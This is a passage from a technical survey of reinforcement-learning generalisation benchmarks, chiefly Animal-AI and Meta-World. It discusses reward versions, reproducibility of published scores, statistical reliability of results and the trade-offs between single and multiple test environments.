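PPO and Dreamer-v3 had the same training, so Dreamer-v3's better result is evidence about the algorithms. Voudouris and colleagues estimated each player's odds of passing (passes divided by failures) relative to random play. The odds were 6.5 times as high for Dreamer-v3, about 22 times for Trrrrr and ironbar, and 47 times for children. PPO did not differ significantly from random play. If a random agent passed 5% of a set of tests, these ratios would give pass rates of about 26% for Dreamer-v3, 54% for the two competition agents and 71% for children.

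### Failing to see or steer

An agent may also fail a reasoning test because it misjudges a distance or can't control its movements. The designers tried to prevent this by giving the agent a simple body and including introductory tests for each kind of object. If an agent fails those, its failures on harder tests are weak evidence about its reasoning. Researchers can also watch recordings, as they did with the agents that ignored food high up. One recording in the study with children showed the two top agents driving into a transparent wall and continuing to push towards the food behind it, which looks like a real failure to make a detour.

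The tool-use tests are harder to interpret. In two of them, the player has to use a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a forbidden area. Human infants can solve similar problems with real objects at about 42 weeks old, yet the children aged 6 to 10 did poorly on average. The block is so large that the player cannot see the whole scene at once. The player's ball cannot grip anything, so the player has to push the block while facing away from the food or reverse into the block. If these difficulties explain the children's poor results, an agent's failure is weak evidence that it doesn't understand cause and effect.

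Control was an even bigger problem for language models. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tests that the children had taken. The models did not train in the arena. They received a written description of the objects and controls, then a picture and their remaining health, and replied with short scripts of commands to turn a given number of degrees or move a given distance.

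The models passed some tests of food retrieval and preferences but few in the harder categories. The children did better in every category, and none of the models beat the ten best competition agents in any category. Mecattaf and colleagues tried adding a worked example to the prompt only in the first three categories, where it made no clear difference overall. Each category result is based on 12 attempts, three at each of four tests, so small differences between the models mean little.

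A model received a new picture only after its script had finished, so if it turned 180 degrees in one script, it could miss food at 90 degrees. Models often lined up with the food almost correctly and then rolled past it. They could send at most 30 scripts per episode, while children and competition agents could correct their course at every moment. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that control may have been harder than reasoning on some tests. They proposed letting models act frame by frame, or training them first on simple navigation. All three models are also far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

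### What happens once the tests are public

Crosby and colleagues published all 900 tests after the competition, so anyone can now train an agent on them, as the Dreamer-v3 experiment openly did. That agent achieved only a modest result despite this access, but a better learner might memorise the tests. The designers asked researchers to disclose their training and said that they were adding a new set of hidden tests.

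In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) gave the agent four jointed legs and replaced the fixed tests with generators, at least one for each category. They included a ready-made training programme that concentrates on tests where the agent's results vary most, and reserved some of the generators' seeds for future evaluations.

The shared training programme trains agents on the same generators that produce the tests, so even tests from reserved seeds would again measure within-distribution generalisation. An agent that passed a detour test, for example, would have practised many other detours. The programme would still remove much of the doubt about developers' guesses, and reserved seeds would stop agents from memorising particular tests. But to compare algorithms fairly on unfamiliar kinds of test, researchers would need a common training set that left out whole categories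 of test.

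## Does learning some robot tasks help an agent learn others? (Meta-World)

Animal-AI let developers train their agents on anything, which made it hard to compare algorithms on unfamiliar kinds of test. Meta-World, released in October 2019, specifies both the training tasks and the test tasks. It has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In the hardest mode, an agent practises 45 of them and then gets a few attempts at learning each of the other five. The best algorithm in the first experiments had a 30% success rate on those five. Agents have since passed 50%, but under easier conditions.

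### From running speeds to new skills

Meta-learning is supposed to make new tasks quicker to learn, but most earlier tests of it used tasks that were nearly identical. In one popular test, a simulated robot has to run, and the tasks differ only in the direction or speed required. An agent that has practised many speeds between 0 and 2 might then have to run at 1.3. To succeed, it only has to find the right value of a single number, which is little evidence that it could learn to open a door. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that Atari games, by contrast, differ so much in appearance, controls and aims that learning several together had often made agents worse.

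Yu and colleagues wanted tasks that were clearly different but had something in common. All 50 use the same arm on the same table and require some combination of reaching, pushing and grasping. The agent chooses where to move the gripper and how far to close its fingers. It receives positions as numbers instead of a picture, so it does not have to learn to recognise a drawer by sight.

Within a Meta-World task, the object and the goal change position. Each arrangement is like a level in the other benchmarks, and a few coordinates describe it completely. The tasks themselves differ in kind, since changing the coordinates cannot turn pressing a button into opening a window.

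Yu and colleagues argued that a benchmark needs both kinds of variation. If every task had a fixed layout, an agent could memorise where the door is and where the drawer is. Moving the objects prevents this and also makes the tasks overlap, because closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost the same when the drawer and the block start in similar places.

### Which tasks does the agent practise?

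Meta-World has five evaluation modes. ML stands for meta-learning and MT for multi-task learning, in which one agent learns many tasks at once.

| Mode | Training | Test | What the agent knows about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One task, 50 arrangements | Same task, 10 new arrangements | The goal's position is hidden |
| MT10 | 10 tasks | The same 10 tasks | It receives a label for each task |
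| MT50 | 50 tasks | The same 50 tasks | It receives a label for each task |
| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 other tasks | It receives no label |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 other tasks | It receives no label |

ML1 resembles the older tests, because the agent only has to find a new goal by trial and error. MT10 and MT50 have no held-out tasks. Their 2019 versions also kept the positions of objects and goals fixed, so an agent could in principle have memorised one movement for each task label.

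Only ML10 and ML45 test whether an agent can learn a new task. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure. The test tasks in ML10 are closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing a puck on a shelf and sweeping a puck into a hole. In ML45 they are moving a puck between bins, closing a box, locking a door, unlocking a door and putting the gripper into a hole.

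Yu and colleagues wanted agents to adapt to a test task after only a few episodes. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluation procedure that allows 10 episodes of 500 time steps each. That is 5,000 time steps, compared with a million on each test level in the Sonic benchmark.

### Three ways to use a few episodes

Yu and colleagues tested three meta-learning algorithms, which differ in what changes when the agent meets a new task.

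**MAML** (model-agnostic meta-learning) changes the network's weights. It looks for starting weights from which a small amount of ordinary learning gives a good policy. Write Jᵢ(θ) for the average return on task i with weights θ. After a few episodes of task i, one learning step gives the new weights

θᵢ′ = θ + α × (gradient of Jᵢ at θ),

where α sets the size of the step. MAML chooses θ to maximise the average of Jᵢ(θᵢ′) over the training tasks. The starting weights may therefore perform badly on every task, as long as one step improves them a lot.

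**RL²** uses a network with memory and keeps its weights fixed during the test. At each time step the network receives the new observation and its previous action and reward, and it keeps its memory from one episode to the next. During training, PPO adjusts the weights so that the network uses this memory well. For example, if moving left brought no reward in the first episode, the agent can try moving right in the second.

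**PEARL** also keeps its weights fixed during the test, but it uses the new experience to estimate which task it has been given. A separate network turns that experience into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the task. The policy receives these numbers along with the observation. The estimate becomes more precise with more experience.

### What the first experiments found

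An attempt succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal:

distance between object and goal < ε,

where ε is typically about 5 centimetres. A puck that stops 6 centimetres away counts as a failure, just like a puck that the robot never touched. The advantage of this measure is that a success rate means roughly the same thing in every task, which is not true of the reward.

| Algorithm | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
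|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

None of the algorithms succeeded more than 50% of the time, even on the tasks they had practised. RL² did best on the training tasks in both modes but came last or second to last on the held-out tasks.

MAML scored 25% on ML10's training tasks and 36% on its held-out tasks, a generalisation gap of −11 percentage points. PEARL's gap on ML45 was −19 points. The most likely reason for these negative gaps is that the held-out tasks were easier for these algorithms.

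PEARL scored 0% on ML10 and 30% on ML45, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that more training tasks help. But the two modes have different test tasks, and ML45's may have been easier for PEARL. Testing on the same five tasks after training on either 10 or 45 would settle this. McLean and colleagues later found that MAML performed about equally well with 10, 25 or 45 training tasks.

The multi-task results show that training on several tasks together can hurt performance. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward, could learn each of the 50 tasks to some degree when trained on one at a time. A single SAC network trained on all ten MT10 tasks succeeded only 40% of the time. Giving the network a separate output layer, or head, for each task raised this to 88%, but the same design reached only 36% on MT50. It also helps little with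 a new task because it has no head for it.

### Why five held-out tasks are too few

RL²'s 20% score on ML45 is an average over five test tasks, so RL² could have mastered one task and failed the other four, or succeeded occasionally on all five.

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) gives the scores for each task. MAML succeeded in 42% of attempts at closing a door, 20% at sweeping a puck into a hole and 4% at opening a drawer. It never pulled the lever or placed the puck on the shelf. The average is 13.2%, of which closing the door contributes 8.4 points. The five scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the standard error of the average is 18/√5, or about 8 points. This is only a rough guide, because Yu and colleagues did not choose the test tasks at random. Still, replacing one test task could easily have doubled or halved the average.

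The same study attributes the agent's success at closing doors to its practice at opening them, which it did with 80% success by the end of training. But the agent had also learned to close a drawer, with 55% success, and it almost never managed to open one, so a shared mechanism was evidently not enough for transfer. Closing a door or a drawer takes little more than a push, while opening a drawer takes a grip and a pull. The agent may have transferred a habit of pushing objects and learned nothing general about doors.

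Some of the test tasks barely distinguish between algorithms. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) ranked seven algorithms on each test task throughout training. Five of the seven had exactly the same average rank on ML10's shelf task, and six tied on ML45's bin task. Most of the algorithms probably failed these tasks completely, which leaves about four tasks to determine the overall ranking in each mode.

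The ranking of the algorithms also depends on how researchers combine results across tasks. GLiBRL, the algorithm that You and Kurniawati introduced, had the highest overall success rate on ML10. MAML had a slightly better average rank across the five tasks, 2.25 against 2.50, because GLiBRL did relatively badly at sweeping the puck into the hole.

### Why the shape of the reward matters

A robot arm that moves at random will almost never place a puck on a shelf, so a reward for success alone would teach it very little. Meta-World therefore rewards partial progress, such as moving the gripper towards an object, grasping it and carrying it towards the goal.

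The original rewards, now known as V1, were based on a reward for picking up an object and placing it somewhere else. That reward guided the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, lift, move above the goal and go down again. The designers adapted it to other tasks by removing the steps they didn't need. According to McLean and colleagues, this worked reasonably well for some tasks, but in others even an agent that maximised the reward would not have succeeded often. A low success rate in those tasks may therefore be due more to the reward than to the algorithm.

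Agents that learn many tasks also need rewards of similar size across them. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward rises to about 1,200 per time step. If another task's reward reaches at most 10, a 1% increase in the pick-and-place reward adds 12 points, more than the agent would gain by solving the other task completely. But solving the other task would raise the agent's success rate far more.

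A later set of rewards, V2, keeps the rewards for every task between 0 and 10. It was also designed to let PPO learn each task separately within 20 million time steps, and PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

### How a change of reward altered the rankings

V2 replaced V1 in the software, but both versions were called Meta-World. Researchers who compared their results with older published ones could therefore be comparing different rewards without realising it. To find out how much this mattered, McLean and colleagues ran the main algorithms ten times each with both sets of rewards.

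The table shows three methods that let tasks share parts of a network. The first column gives the MT10 success rates from the 2024 paper in which Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo introduced MOORE. The other columns give the results of the reruns.

| Method | Published in 2024 | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
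| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The published comparison used scores from V1 rewards for Soft Modularization and V2 rewards for PaCo and MOORE. Soft Modularization came last, 17 percentage points behind MOORE. When all three used the same rewards, Soft Modularization came first with either version, although its lead over MOORE with V2 was under 2 points. Switching reward versions changed PaCo's score by 47 points, far more than the largest difference between methods in the published comparison.

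The results are less clear for MT50. MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 12 points, but in the reruns with V2 rewards the two scored almost the same, at 65.3% and 65.8%. However, another table in *Meta-World+* lists MOORE at 72.0% with the same rewards, so part of its lead may have been real.

McLean and colleagues could not reproduce other published scores. PCGrad, which adjusts a network's updates when two tasks pull it in opposite directions, had a published success rate of 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but they got 70.5% and 45.8%. They suspected that the original experiments had used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

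Every multi-task method in the study did better with V2. All of them build on SAC, which has to predict future reward. McLean and colleagues attributed the difference to SAC's prediction errors, which were much larger with V1, where rewards differ so much in size.

The meta-learning algorithms behaved differently. MAML had similar success rates on held-out tasks with the V1 and V2 rewards, and RL² with V2 was statistically indistinguishable from both. RL² with V1 did much worse, about as badly as in 2019. Its network takes the previous reward as an input, so McLean and colleagues suggested that the huge V1 rewards had made it hard to train. If they are right, MAML's large lead over RL² on ML10 in 2019 came mostly from the scale of the reward. However, RL² had the best results of the three algorithms on the training tasks in 2019, which does not fit this explanation neatly.

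The best-performing methods also changed when Yu and colleagues updated their paper for V2. RL² overtook MAML on ML10's held-out tasks after enough training. On ML45, PEARL did worse than both, although it had come first in the original experiments.

### What McLean and colleagues recommended

McLean and colleagues restored V1 alongside V2, so researchers can choose either and reproduce older results. They recommended that researchers always report the version they used and run competing methods themselves instead of copying published scores. They also recommended that benchmark designers document every change that could affect results and keep rewards on a similar scale across tasks.

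Researchers have followed this advice only in part. You and Kurniawati used the new software, stated that they chose V2, and reran three of the competing algorithms, but took the other algorithms' scores from an earlier paper.

McLean and colleagues also thought the step from ML1 to ML10 was too large. Existing algorithms do fairly well with new positions in a familiar task but poorly with new tasks, and the benchmark has nothing in between. They suggested that future benchmarks fill this gap with a wider range of tasks, perhaps with different robots.

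Their version adds sets of 25 tasks, mainly to save time. A training run took them about 6 hours on MT10, 12 on MT25 and 25 on MT50. Researchers can also now choose their own training and test tasks, which is more useful for studying transfer. They could train one group of agents on a set of tasks that includes opening a door and another group on a set without it, then test both on closing a door. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much learning to open a door helped, which the standard ML10 score cannot show.

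That score does suggest that training on other tasks helps in general. In V2, PPO had 20 million time steps to learn a single task from scratch, 4,000 times as many as in 10 episodes. An untrained agent would be very unlikely to learn to sweep a puck into a hole in only 10 episodes. But testing untrained agents with the same few episodes would be a useful check, especially on a task as simple as pushing a door shut.

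### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest scores on held-out tasks come from agents that receive extra help. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) trained agents whose memory is a small neural network that keeps learning during each episode. These agents succeeded more than 50% of the time on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45. The paper reports a lead of up to about 40 percentage points over several other algorithms that it tested under the same rules, so easier conditions alone don't explain the improvement.

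The conditions were easier, though. The agents could see the goal's coordinates, which McLean and colleagues' version hides in the meta-learning modes, so they mainly had to work out what kind of task they were facing. They also had up to 25 episodes on each test task instead of 10.

An experiment by Najar and colleagues supports this reading. They stopped the memory from learning within episodes, but let the agent keep its summaries of earlier ones. This made little difference on ML10 but a large one on ML1's pushing task, where the agent had to discover a hidden goal. On ML10, the agents therefore seem to have relied mostly on skills they already had rather than on learning during the episode.

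GLiBRL had no practice episodes on the test tasks. The GLiBRL paper, by You and Kurniawati, calls this zero-shot, but the term is looser here than in the CoinRun experiments. The network's weights stay fixed, but the agent still learns within the episode by updating its estimate of the task as it acts.

Other agents learn from demonstrations. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that learns by imitation and then fine-tunes on a few examples of each new task. On ML10 it succeeded 87% of the time on training tasks and 57% on held-out ones. On ML45 the figures were 79% and 38%. These scores are hard to compare with those of agents that have to find a solution from reward, because a demonstration shows the agent what to do.

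Higher scores often come from tests with no held-out tasks. The agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) succeeded 74.5% of the time across all 50 tasks, using only camera images and 15 million time steps of experience. This is well above the 36% that the best method achieved on MT50 in 2019, but the agent had practised every task it was tested on.

The name of the mode also doesn't reliably show whether an agent was tested on new tasks. The experiments in *CSO* (2026) use only the 45 training tasks in ML45. The agent learns from 100 expert demonstrations of each task, receives an instruction such as "close the drawer", and is scored on those same 45 tasks.

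## Why can the scores of these benchmarks not be compared directly?

The eight benchmarks differ in nearly every choice that affects a score. In the table, the GVG-AI row describes the experiments of Justesen and colleagues, and the Meta-World row describes the two modes with held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | What varies between episodes | What is held out | Learning during the test | Metric | Human baseline |
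|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic | The level, in joint training | 11 of 58 levels | 1 million time steps per level | Average return over those steps | 4 people |
| GVG-AI | Layout of the generated level | 60 generated and 5 human-made levels per game | None | Average points | None |
| CoinRun | Layout and obstacles | New levels from the same generator | None | Share of levels solved | None |
| Obstacle Tower | Floor plans, room contents and appearance | 5 towers and, in the strong test, a visual theme | None | Floors completed | 15 people |
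| bsuite | Depends on the experiment (the digit shown, for example) | Nothing | All learning counts | 0 to 1, mostly based on regret | None |
| Animal-AI | The arena | 300 tests in 900 variants, secret until after the competition | None | Share of tests passed | 52 children on 40 tests, added in 2022 |
| Meta-World | The task and the positions of object and goal | 5 tasks | A few episodes per task | Success rate | None |
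| Safety Gym | Positions of objects | Nothing | All learning counts towards the cost rate | Return, cost and cost rate | None |

### Putting scores on one scale

Points, floors and percentages are easy to convert. Researchers often rescale scores between two reference values:

rescaled score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference).

Scores on Atari games are usually scaled between random play and an average human player, whereas bsuite scores are scaled between random play and the best possible play.

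A normalised score depends heavily on the high reference. With zero as the low reference, joint PPO's Sonic score is 42% of the human score but 31% of the available points. Rainbow's 3.4 floors on new Obstacle Towers are 22% of the human score but 14% of the 25 floors. The 42% and 22% also don't show that the Sonic agent generalised twice as well, because it had 18 hours to practise on each test level, while Rainbow had no practice on the test towers. The human players also prepared differently. The Sonic players practised for two hours beforehand and the Obstacle Tower players for five minutes.

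Another algorithm can also serve as the reference, as PPO does in Safety Gym's results. This gives a lot of weight to tasks where the reference algorithm is weak. Suppose PPO scores 1 out of 10 on one task and 8 on another. A new method that scores 3 on the first task triples PPO's score there, but even a perfect 10 on the second would improve on PPO by only a quarter.

Even within bsuite, equal scores can mean different things. In the MNIST bandit, an agent with 75% of the regret of random play scores 0.25. In the memory length experiment, the score is the share of runs in which the agent's regret is below 75% of random play's. Random play is right half the time in this experiment, so an agent passes a run if it is right in more than 62.5% of episodes. An agent that was right in 63% of episodes at every length would score 1, the same as an agent that never made a mistake.

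Scores also depend on when they are measured. In the Sonic results of Nichol and colleagues, joint PPO averaged 1,410 points on Metropolis Act 3 over the whole test period, while Rainbow averaged 1,178. By the end of the period, Rainbow was ahead by 2,279 to 2,004. On Lava Reef Act 1, Rainbow had the higher average but joint PPO had the higher final score. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show that the agent that learns faster does not necessarily finish with the higher score.

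Some of the differences in the table are unavoidable. When the goal changes between tasks, as in Meta-World, an agent that isn't told the goal needs a few attempts to discover it, so a strict zero-shot test would be unfair. In CoinRun the goal never changes, so the agent doesn't need to be told the goal or given extra attempts. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any single measure could cover such different problems, since a change that improves generalisation in one setting may harm it in another.

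### When the gap and the test score disagree

Scores are easier to compare within one benchmark, but an agent with a smaller generalisation gap can still score lower on new levels. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.7 percentage points and solved 87.6% of new levels, while IMPALA trained on 4,000 levels had a gap of 1.8 points and solved 95.9%.

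An agent that has learned little can show only a small drop in score. PPO trained on 100 Obstacle Towers completed 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 floors in the benchmark's three tests, a drop of 0.4 floors. Rainbow's score dropped by 4.0 floors, but it still did better than PPO in all three tests.

The gap is more useful alongside the other two numbers, because

test score = training score − gap.

A lead on new levels can therefore come from a higher training score, a smaller gap or both. The next table splits IMPALA's lead over Nature-CNN into these two parts, in percentage points, for two sizes of training set.

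| Training levels | IMPALA's lead on new levels | Part due to a higher training score | Part due to a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 16,000 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

IMPALA's two leads over Nature-CNN are almost equal but have different causes. With 500 training levels, both networks had nearly mastered the training set, but IMPALA kept more of its skill on new levels. With 16,000, both performed nearly as well on new levels as on the training set, but Nature-CNN had learned less. A researcher who wanted to improve Nature-CNN would try regularisation with 500 levels, and a better network or longer training with 16,000.

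Kirk and colleagues give one reason to prefer an agent with a small gap between its training and test scores, even if its test score is lower. Benchmark tasks are often very unlike the tasks people eventually want agents to do. If an agent's score drops little on new levels, its users may have more assurance that its performance elsewhere will resemble its performance in training. This could matter for a robot near people, where an unpleasant surprise is worse than mediocre work. But a small gap on one set of levels does not guarantee a small gap under a different kind of change.

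### Tuning on the test levels

Developers can learn from the test levels even when the agent is frozen and cannot. If they try many versions of the agent and keep the one with the best test score, they are using the test levels for training, only more slowly. When OpenAI announced the Retro Contest, it raised the related concern that testing agents where they trained favours algorithms that are good at memorising and have many hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training.

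The size of the problem depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, about the average number in the Retro Contest. If the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 200 points, the highest score will be about 370 points too high on average. In CoinRun, using 10,000 test levels reduces the error from the choice of levels to about 0.4 percentage points, so the same selection would add less than one percentage point.

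In supervised learning, the usual remedy is to tune on a third set of examples, the validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end. The Retro Contest's leaderboard levels served as a validation set and its final levels as a test set. OpenAI needed people to design both sets, but anyone with a level generator can make a new test set by choosing new seeds.

Testing on new seeds does not rule out every kind of tuning. A team that has tried hundreds of settings on CoinRun may have found ones that suit its level generator, and these will do well on any new levels the generator produces. Only testing on levels from another source, such as GVG-AI's human-made ones, could reveal this.

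### Too few training runs

Two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same levels can score quite differently because training involves chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this could mislead researchers. It used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent has only two to three hours of play to learn each one. Most published results came from three or five training runs per game.

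Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what researchers with fewer runs might have reported. The usual summary score averages the runs for each game and takes the median of those averages. This median varied so much between samples that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. A reliable median would take about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could still show a difference of 20%.

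Few researchers could afford that many runs. Just five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games, under the standard rules, take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for ways to get more information from a few runs. One is to report a confidence interval, which they calculate with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
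2. Calculate the overall score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. For eight runs with rescaled scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 9.3, the ordinary mean is 1.5, higher than seven of the eight scores, while the interquartile mean is 0.45. Detecting a given improvement takes fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

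The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, which may be the most interesting part of a generalisation benchmark's results. An agent that fails completely on a quarter of the tasks could have the same interquartile mean as one that does fairly well on them. In Animal-AI, the discarded scores would include results from many of the tests on tool use and hidden food. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which shows such failures.

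They applied their methods to Procgen, the set of 16 generated games that followed the eight benchmarks, using ten runs per game. For each claim that a new algorithm X was better than an older one Y, they estimated

probability of improvement = average over games of P(a run of X scores higher than a run of Y).

If two algorithms were equally good, the probability that one does better than the other would be about 50%. For UCB-DrAC's claimed improvement over PLR, it was only 40–50%. For several other claimed improvements, it was between 50% and 70%. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method that is only slightly better on every game can get a high value. But a value below 50% is hard to reconcile with a claim that a method is generally better.

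The first results on most of the eight benchmarks also came from few runs: three per algorithm in Sonic and Safety Gym, four for most settings in GVG-AI and five in CoinRun's main experiment. The bsuite of Osband and colleagues uses 20 seeds for each of its basic experiments, which is practical because no environment takes more than 30 minutes to run.

More runs cannot make up for too few test levels. If chance differences between levels and between runs are independent, then roughly

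(standard error)² = (variance between levels)/L + (variance between runs)/R,

where L is the number of test levels and R the number of runs. In CoinRun, L is 10,000, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the runs. For IMPALA with 500 training levels, five runs give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, and 20 runs would roughly halve it. In Sonic, the uncertainty comes mainly from having only 11 levels, and extra runs would hardly reduce it.

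The stratified bootstrap has the same limitation. It resamples the runs but always keeps the same games, so its interval describes what would happen if researchers repeated the training. On Meta-World, the interval could be narrow even if it were very uncertain how the agent would do on five other tasks.

More runs also cannot correct for a difference in scoring rules. An algorithm called CURL appeared better than DER on Atari 100k partly because its score was the maximum of several evaluations, while DER's was taken at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far higher than CURL. Mixing results from different versions of Meta-World's reward function distorted comparisons in a similar way.

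### Finding out why an agent failed

A precise test score can show that an agent fails on a fifth of new levels, but not why it fails. In CoinRun, the failed levels may have wider chasms, more enemies or an unfamiliar combination of the two. The seed determines all of these at once, so a researcher cannot change one on its own.

Kirk and colleagues make this their main criticism of benchmarks that rely purely on procedural generation. Their survey covers 55 environments, of which 21 use generators controlled by a seed. When the seed is the only control, they argue, the only meaningful choice left to researchers is how many levels to train on. This gives three kinds of test:

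- **One training level:** the agent trains on a single level and faces the whole level distribution in the test. Kirk and colleagues found no purely generated benchmark that does this, probably because it is so hard. The Obstacle Tower agents that trained on one tower came close.
- **A small training set:** the agent trains on a limited number of levels and again faces the whole distribution. CoinRun's experiments with 100 to 16,000 levels are of this kind.
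- **Almost all levels:** the agent trains on the whole distribution except for some levels kept back for testing. CoinRun's unlimited training set is practically the same.

Kirk and colleagues consider the last of these a weak test of generalisation, since it mainly rules out memorising. They still think researchers throughout reinforcement learning should use it instead of the old practice of testing agents on their training levels.

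Researchers can test generalisation in many more ways if they can set each feature of a level separately. They can test values inside or outside the training range, as Packer and colleagues did with pendulum lengths. They can also test new combinations of familiar values. In an example from the survey, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The test then sets both to 0.5. The agent has trained on each value but never on both together, so a failure would show that it had not learned to combine what it learned about each.

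The survey also ranks these tests by how hard they are likely to be. Values between familiar ones should be easiest if the feature has a natural order, as friction and the number of enemies do. New combinations that involve features without an order come next, followed by values beyond the familiar range. The hardest case is a new value of a feature without an order, such as a new visual theme in Obstacle Tower. The Industrial theme, for example, is neither between the Ancient and Moorish themes nor beyond them on a scale. Rainbow's poor result with a new theme fits this ranking, though one result cannot confirm it.

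The eight benchmarks give researchers different amounts of control over the levels. In Obstacle Tower, researchers can choose the theme and let the generator arrange the rooms, a combination that Kirk and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks. The GVG-AI generators of Justesen and colleagues have a difficulty setting, but it changes the layout and the number of objects together, so researchers cannot tell which of them caused a failure. Langosco and colleagues had to alter CoinRun to separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level.

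The case for random generation is that it takes little work and its levels are hard to memorise. One short program gives CoinRun four billion levels. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is often the only good way to get enough variety, especially in layouts. Setting every feature by hand quickly becomes unmanageable, since five features with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. A random generator may also produce awkward combinations that designers choosing test conditions one by one would not have thought to test.

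This defence works well for a benchmark that only has to measure how often agents succeed on new levels of a familiar kind. It is weaker when researchers want to know what to fix. A generator could serve both purposes with little extra work if it let users override individual choices and recorded the rest. Researchers could then train on random levels, look for features that the failed levels share, and change those features one at a time to check whether they caused the failures.

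## Is generalisation better measured in one complex environment or in many different ones?

After CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues built their next benchmark from many simple games rather than one richer game. They released it in December 2019 as Procgen Benchmark, which has 16 procedurally generated games. They accepted that a single complex environment has advantages, but thought earlier studies had used too few environments to support general conclusions. They were probably right when it comes to comparing learning algorithms, because the better of two algorithms in one game can be the worse in another. But researchers train a new agent for each Procgen game, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can carry a skill from one game to the next.

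### The case for one environment

An agent can only transfer what its training and test environments have in common. Keys open doors in every Obstacle Tower, so it is fair to expect an agent that has used keys in 100 towers to use them in a new one. If it were tested on a different game, in which keys were worthless and doors were deadly, it would fail. That failure would not show a weakness in the agent, because nothing in its training could have prepared it. Cobbe and colleagues make a similar point about Animal-AI and Meta-World, where shared physics makes it plausible that an agent could cope with a new task.

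A complex environment also requires an agent to combine skills. To leave floor 10 of the tower, an agent has to recognise a block and a target, work out that the block belongs on the target, and steer the block across the room. An agent might pass separate tests of vision, planning and control but fail when it needs all three at once, and a collection of small games could miss that failure.

Scoring is also simpler with a single environment. A result such as "ten floors" is easy to understand on its own, while scores from a fish game and a maze game have to be put on a common scale before they can be averaged.

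### The case against one environment

When a task requires several skills at once, it is hard to tell which one an agent lacks. In Obstacle Tower, agents got stuck at the locked doors, and their score was the same whether they lacked memory, exploration or the ability to generalise.

Every generator also has quirks that can distort a result. CoinRun always puts the coin at the right-hand end of each level, so a method that merely encouraged agents to keep moving right would appear to improve generalisation if researchers tested it only on CoinRun.

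Complex worlds also tend to be slow. At 100 time steps per second, the upper end of what Juliani and colleagues measured for Obstacle Tower, one copy of the game would need 23 days to produce 200 million time steps. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, and at 2,000 steps per second one copy produces the same number in 28 hours. Researchers can shorten both times by running many copies at once, but they have to pay for the computers. This objection applies to elaborate graphics and physics, though, and not to a simple single game like CoinRun.

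The most serious objection to using one environment is that a finding from one game may not hold in others. In the first Obstacle Tower experiments, Rainbow easily beat PPO on new towers, but in Sonic, PPO came out slightly ahead after joint training. Cobbe and colleagues compared the two algorithms on all 16 Procgen games with unlimited training levels. PPO was much more consistent, but Rainbow did significantly better in several games, so a researcher who tested only one game could have concluded that either algorithm was better, depending on the game. Even this comparison depended on tuning, since Rainbow hardly learned anything with its default settings and improved greatly once the team averaged its updates over eight parallel workers.

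### What averaging over games can and cannot do

Testing on more games makes a comparison more reliable, as extra test levels would have in Sonic. If the games are a random sample and one method's lead over another has a standard deviation of σ across games, the average lead over G games has a standard error of σ/√G. With σ = 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a near-perfect score, the standard error is 0.2 for one game and 0.05 for 16. A true average lead of 0.1 would be too small to detect reliably with one game, but would be twice the standard error with 16.

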